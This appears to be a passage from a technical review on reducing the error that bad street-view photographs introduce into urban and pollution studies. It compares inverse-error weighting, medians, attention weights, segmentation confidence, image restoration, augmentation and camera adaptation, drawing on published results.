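A quality threshold either keeps or discards each photograph, even though quality varies by degrees, and a strict threshold leaves some streets with no photographs. Reweighting keeps every photograph but gives doubtful ones less weight in the average. Researchers can also repair or replace bad photographs, or use a vision model that is less affected by them.

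### Weights from the expected error

Suppose photograph i gives a class share of xᵢ and has a weight of wᵢ. The weighted average for the location is

Σ wᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Let vᵢ be the photograph's expected squared error, meaning the average squared distance between its reading and the location's true average share. If the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the weighted average is

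Σ wᵢ²vᵢ ÷ (Σ wᵢ)²

Moving a little weight from one photograph to another doesn't change the denominator, but it changes the numerator in proportion to the difference between their values of wᵢvᵢ. The error is therefore smallest when wᵢvᵢ is the same for every photograph, so each weight should be proportional to 1 ÷ vᵢ.

In the earlier filtering example, the road share varied between good photographs with a standard deviation of 0.12, so v = 0.12² = 0.0144. For a washed-out photograph, a shift of 0.35 raises v to 0.0144 + 0.35² = 0.1369. Its weight should therefore be 0.0144 ÷ 0.1369 = 0.105, about a tenth of a good photograph's.

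This is too generous if all the bad photographs err in the same direction, because the formula assumes that their errors partly cancel. In Guangzhou, the example photographs with blur or wrong exposure all showed too much road. Vision-language models behave similarly, since damage nearly always made streets look worse in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*. If B bad photographs share the same shift d, and good photographs have a standard deviation of s, the best weight for each bad one is

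s² ÷ (s² + B × d²)

With 4 washed-out photographs this is 1/35, and with 40 it is about 1/340. The next table shows what the more generous weight costs.

| Treatment of the bad photographs | Squared error, 4 bad out of 20 | Squared error, 40 bad out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Weight of 0.105 | 0.00094 | 0.00017 |
| Dropped | 0.00090 | 0.00009 |

With 20 photographs, it hardly matters whether the weight is small or zero. With 200, a small weight gives nearly twice the error of zero weight, though the error is still about 30 times smaller than with no treatment.

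Reweighting is more useful when the detector is unreliable. Only 32% of the photographs flagged by the blur detector in the earlier example were blurred, so dropping every flagged photograph would also discard the other 68%. If each blurred photograph had a shift of 0.35, the expected squared error of a flagged photograph would be 0.0144 + 0.32 × 0.1225 = 0.0536, and its weight would be 0.27.

Weighting can't help a location where every photograph is equally bad, because the weights cancel out and leave the plain average. The total weight still shows the problem, since 20 washed-out photographs weigh only as much as 2.1 good ones. A researcher can use this total to give the location less weight when fitting the regression. Using one weight per photograph instead of one per class also makes sense, because the averaged shares then still add up to one.

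Researchers rarely do any of this. Zhong and colleagues took the plain mean of each class share, and *CityLens* (2025), a benchmark for predicting social and economic conditions from city images, averages ten street-view images per region. No street-view study appears to have compared quality weights with a plain average at the same locations.

### Medians and trimmed means

A median is the middle value, and a trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. Both limit the influence of extreme values, and neither needs a detector. *From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators* describes software that can map the mean or median score of each point.

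But they can fail badly on street photographs because views along the road and views to the side have very different class shares. For example, five spots might each have the four views from the first worked example, with a road share of 0.40 ahead, 0.36 behind and 0.12 on each side, so the true average is 0.25. Suppose a washed-out sideways view gives 0.47, and the trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest fifth of the values.

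| Washed-out sideways views | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Median per direction, then mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 20 (two per side) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

A single bad photograph moves the median from 0.24 to 0.36 because it changes the balance between the sideways views and the others. With four bad photographs, the trimmed mean is also worse than the plain mean, because it removes four good sideways views with little road along with the four washed-out views.

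Taking the median within each direction and then averaging the four medians avoids the problem. But it fails once three of the five photographs in one direction are bad, which can easily happen when a car drives into a low sun. The medians of different classes also may not add up to one.

If the good photographs cluster around a single value, the ordinary median works better than the mean. For example, if they have a standard deviation of 0.12 and a fifth of all the photographs are shifted by 0.35, the median moves by about 0.04 and the mean by 0.07.

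### Weights that a network learns

In multiple-instance learning, a network receives a set of photographs with a single label for the set. An attention mechanism gives each photograph a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the photographs' features with those weights. The network learns the scoring rule while it learns to predict the label. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a bad photograph gets a tenth of a good one's weight if its score is about 2.3 lower.

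*Detecting Neighborhood Gentrification at Scale via Street-level Visual Data* (2023) applies this to street photographs of neighbourhoods, where a few signs of renovation may matter more than dozens of ordinary views. Its weights should favour photographs that help to predict gentrification, which are not necessarily the sharp ones. If washed-out photographs were more common on wide, polluted roads, a network trained the same way to predict pollution might even give them more weight.

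The method also needs many labelled places. Guangzhou's 4,617 measured cells may be enough for a simple scoring rule, but the network could easily memorise Blacksburg's 422 points.

### Weights from the segmentation model's uncertainty

A segmentation network converts its scores into a probability for each class, and the highest probability is its confidence in the label. A researcher could give less weight to photographs with low average confidence, if confidence falls as the labels get worse.

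Expected calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator groups pixels by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If the network gives a group of pixels 90% confidence and is right on 70% of them, the gap for that group is 0.20.

Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, measured this calibration error on Cityscapes pictures with noise, blur, extra brightness, JPEG compression or fog. For a single network it rose from 0.063 on clean pictures to 0.070 under mild damage and 0.153 under strong damage. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on separate pictures. Applied to the averaged probabilities of several networks, it reduced the error to 0.011 on clean pictures but only to 0.062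 on strongly damaged ones. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) found that newer networks label unfamiliar scenes more accurately than older ones, but that calibration error rises sharply for all of them.

Poorly calibrated confidence can still rank pixels usefully. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) tested a network built on SAM2, a predecessor of SAM 3. On Cityscapes pictures with artificial rain, 81% of the wrongly labelled pixels were in the more uncertain half of their picture, compared with 76% on the clean pictures. But this measure compares pixels only within one picture, so it does not show whether bad photographs get lower confidence overall than good ones, as weighting photographs by confidence would require.

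Landgraf and colleagues also tried four ways of improving the uncertainty estimates, and none was best everywhere. Averaging the predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of each picture lowered the calibration error from 5.1% to 0.8% in rain but raised it from 3.1% to 7.5% in fog. Using ten final stages instead of one identified the pixels the model got wrong more reliably, but took 315 milliseconds per picture instead of 59. For Guangzhou's 382,755 photographs, that would mean about 34 hours of computing instead of 6, which is practical.

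Confidence is not a suitable weight by itself. In the earlier calculation, the network's confidence was 87% for a sharp façade and 60% for a washed-out one. Weighting by these numbers would give the washed-out photograph 69% of a good one's weight, when it should get a tenth or less. A researcher would first have to damage good photographs, measure the squared error at each level of confidence, and calculate the weights from those errors.

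Researchers can also include uncertainty directly in the class shares. Where the network gives road a probability of 60%, they can count 0.6 of a pixel as road instead of a whole one. If the washed-out patch is really a façade, this removes 40% of the false road, provided the probabilities are accurate.

### Repairing the picture

Repair changes the pixels before the vision model sees them. For wrong exposure, multiplying the pixels helps only where they have not clipped.

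Newer methods fill clipped areas with a diffusion model, a network that generates images. *HDR Reconstruction Boosting with Training-Free and Exposure-Consistent Diffusion* (2026) describes the result as plausible content. *LEDiff* (2024) calls it hallucinated detail and points out that comparing it with the original scene is a poor test, because invented content will differ from that scene. Invented detail is acceptable in a holiday picture, but in a pollution study the repaired photograph would show a typical street instead of the one at that address. It would also pass the quality tests, so nobody would know to give it less weight.

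The evidence on brightening dark pictures is mixed. *Recognition-Oriented Low-Light Image Enhancement based on Global and Pixelwise Optimization* (2025) found that two well-known methods, Zero-DCE and LLFlow, made segmentation worse than leaving the pictures dark. In *ELVIS* (2025), a study of dark video, a network run on brightened frames mistook buildings for part of a truck and detected a dog and people that were not there. The method that produced the most realistic frames was less useful to the network than another method.

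*DARD* (2026) raised SegFormer's mIoU on dark photographs from 18.8 to 27.3. The test used pairs of dark and normally lit photographs of the same scene, and treated the labels from the normally lit one as correct. This test suits street-view work well because it measures how much of the feature shift the repair removes. Even after the repair, most of the overlap between the dark photographs' labels and the well-lit ones' was still missing.

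Guan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared repairing damaged photographs with training the networks further in *Restoration Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation on Low Quality Images*. They tested five networks on general photographs with simulated damage and on 100 photographs with real damage. Each network labelled the pictures first untreated, then after a diffusion model had restored them. They also trained each network further on pictures with simulated damage. The table gives the mIoU.

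| Network | Simulated: untreated | Simulated: restored | Simulated: further training | Real: untreated | Real: restored | Real: further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 37.2 | 45.6 | 44.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| PEM | 33.6 | 45.5 | 41.5 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| SegFormer | 26.4 | 44.3 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| FeedFormer | 22.6 | 41.4 | 24.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 19.2 |
| SeaFormer | 16.4 | 38.1 | 23.2 | 15.5 | 17.9 | 15.0 |

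Restoration added 15.8 points on average under simulated damage but only 1.1 under real damage, and it made PEM worse. The gain was larger under simulated damage partly because the restoration model had been trained on the same kind of damage. In one example, it turned a blurred bag on a bicycle into a sharp box, which the network then mislabelled. Guan and colleagues' network, which builds restoration into segmentation, reached 39.8 on the real photographs, 5 points more than the best alternative.

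*UDA-Restoration* (2026) reports better segmentation after restoring degraded driving pictures, which are closer to street-view images. *Restore What Matters* (2026) explains why such gains are inconsistent. A restoration model adds details that it predicts should be in the picture, and if these are wrong, the recognition model makes a confident mistake. The paper proposes training the two models together.

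Mild colour casts are the easiest defect to repair. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) found that wrong white balance harmed classification and segmentation, and tested both correcting the pictures and training on pictures with simulated casts. The second method gave the best segmentation of pictures with strong casts. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), a thesis that includes the same work, reports notable improvements from both methods.

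### Using a different photograph

A neighbouring photograph is often already in the average, so using it to replace a bad one only doubles its weight. If 4 of 20 photographs are bad and 4 good neighbours take their places, the random error variance is 12% higher than after dropping the bad ones. The swap is worthwhile if the neighbour faces the same direction and that direction would otherwise have too few photographs. A neighbour from the same drive may also have the same defect, especially when the sun is low.

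A photograph from another date adds new information and probably has different light. Its main drawback is that the street may look different. In Zhao and colleagues' 40 cities, the vegetation share differed between seasons by 0.071 on average, much less than a shift of 0.35. If the squared error grows by about 0.071², such a photograph should get roughly three-quarters of a good one's weight in an average of greenery. Choosing a photograph from the same season would reduce the difference. For pollution predictions, the replacement should also come from close to the period of the measurements, in case the street has changed.

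There is some indirect evidence that photographs of neighbouring places and photographs from other dates carry similar information. *Learning Street View Representations with Spatiotemporal Contrast* (2025) trained networks to give similar outputs for related photographs, then used the averaged outputs to predict social and economic indicators. The average R² was 0.561 when the related photographs were altered copies of one image, 0.571 when they showed the same place on different dates, and 0.589 when they showed neighbouring places. The differences are small, and the experiment did not replace any bad photographs.

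### Training on damaged pictures

A network can learn to handle defects if its training pictures contain them. But in Guan and colleagues' test, further training on pictures with simulated damage raised scores by 6.3 points on such pictures and, on average, did not raise them on pictures with real damage.

Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, trained networks on images altered in colour, brightness, blur, noise and geometry. They repeatedly measured which strengths of each change harmed the network most and drew training examples from those. On Cityscapes, they compared PSPNet trained this way with PSPNet trained by the best available standard method.

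| Test pictures | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| The kinds of change used in training | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| Other artificial corruptions | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Real bad weather and night (ACDC) | 25.8 | 26.3 |

The gain shrinks from 6.3 points on familiar kinds of image damage to half a point on photographs taken in real bad conditions. The method also brightens pictures by blending them with white. This reduces contrast, as simulated fog does, instead of clipping the highlights, so the network does not learn what overexposure looks like.

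Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, repainted Cityscapes pictures in the styles of random paintings. In some versions they divided each picture into cells and gave every cell a different style. Texture then no longer indicates the class, so the network has to rely more on shapes. Their robustness score, the average mIoU on damaged pictures divided by the mIoU on clean ones, rose from 27% to 54% for DeepLabV3+ and from 33% to 58% for SegFormer.

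Part of this increase comes from a lower score on clean pictures, and the networks lost most on rare classes. Repainting only a quarter or half of the cells kept the clean score almost unchanged and still improved robustness, but by less. The damage included noise, reduced contrast and blur, but no clipping. Shape cues should help with blurred façades, but not where overexposure has erased the border between façade and road.

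Clipped pictures would be simple to add to the training set by scaling up pixel values and capping them at 255. The network could then learn that a white patch is more likely to be sky or a pale façade than asphalt, because bright surfaces clip first. This might reduce how often it mistakes other surfaces for road in overexposed photographs, but it would not recover the borders lost to clipping.

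### Adapting the network to a poor camera

If all the images in a collection come from one poor camera, a researcher can adapt the network to that camera. Fei (2022) did this in a master's thesis on air pollution in Taichung, Taiwan, *Estimating Spatiotemporal Variations in Pollutant Concentration*. In September 2020, a vehicle drove repeatedly along one boulevard, measuring carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides, particle number and black carbon every two seconds, while a camera at the front recorded video at only 320 by 160 pixels.

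Nobody had labelled the Taichung pictures, so Fei used CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert one style of image into another without matched pairs. It made the labelled Cityscapes pictures look as if the Taichung camera had taken them. A segmentation network, DeepLabV2, then learned from the converted pictures and their original labels. Before this adaptation, the network had labelled road as car, whereas in Guangzhou the error was to label other things as road. The class wrongly predicted therefore depends on the camera and the network, so a correction from one city may not work in another.

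Fei then fitted random forests to the pixel counts and driving speed, to map and other non-image data, and to all of these combined. The table shows the cross-validated R² without and with adaptation.

| Pollutant | Images and speed only | No images | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.25 → 0.35 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.79 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.08 → 0.17 | 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
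| Particle number | 0.06 → 0.15 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.61 |
| Black carbon | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.78 → 0.88 |

The models without images also improved for three pollutants, although adapting a vision model can't affect models that don't use images. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the random split of the data. For nitrogen oxides, that difference accounts for about 0.11 of the 0.17 gain in the model with all inputs. The remaining gains suggest that adaptation helped, but by less than the headline figures. The journal version, *Adapting Public Annotated Data Sets and Low-Quality Dash Cameras for Spatiotemporal Estimation* (2024), also reports an improvement for all four pollutants.

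The high R² values depend on the random split. Readings two seconds apart are nearly the same, so the training data contained close neighbours of almost every test reading. When Fei held out a whole day instead, R² with all inputs fell to 0.09 for carbon dioxide. It was negative for the others, which is worse than predicting the average, and was lowest for black carbon at −1.60. Fei ran this test only with adaptation, so it does not show whether adaptation helps on a new day.

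### Which remedy suits which defect

The choice depends on how much information the defect has destroyed and whether the researcher has another photograph.

| Defect | First choice | If there is no other photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | Drop it, or use another date | Treat the photograph as missing; do not fill in the white areas |
| Severe underexposure | Drop it, or use another date | Brighten it and give it a low weight |
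| Moderate underexposure | Brighten it, after a test with the same network | The same |
| Blur | Keep it for large classes such as road; drop it for thin or small ones | Use a sturdier network, then reduce the weight |
| Mild colour cast | Keep it at full weight | Correct the colours if the network is sensitive to them |
| The same fault throughout a collection | Adapt the network to the camera and refit the regression | The same |

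Overexposure is the defect for which repair and sturdier training have the least evidence, which leaves dropping the photograph or finding another one.
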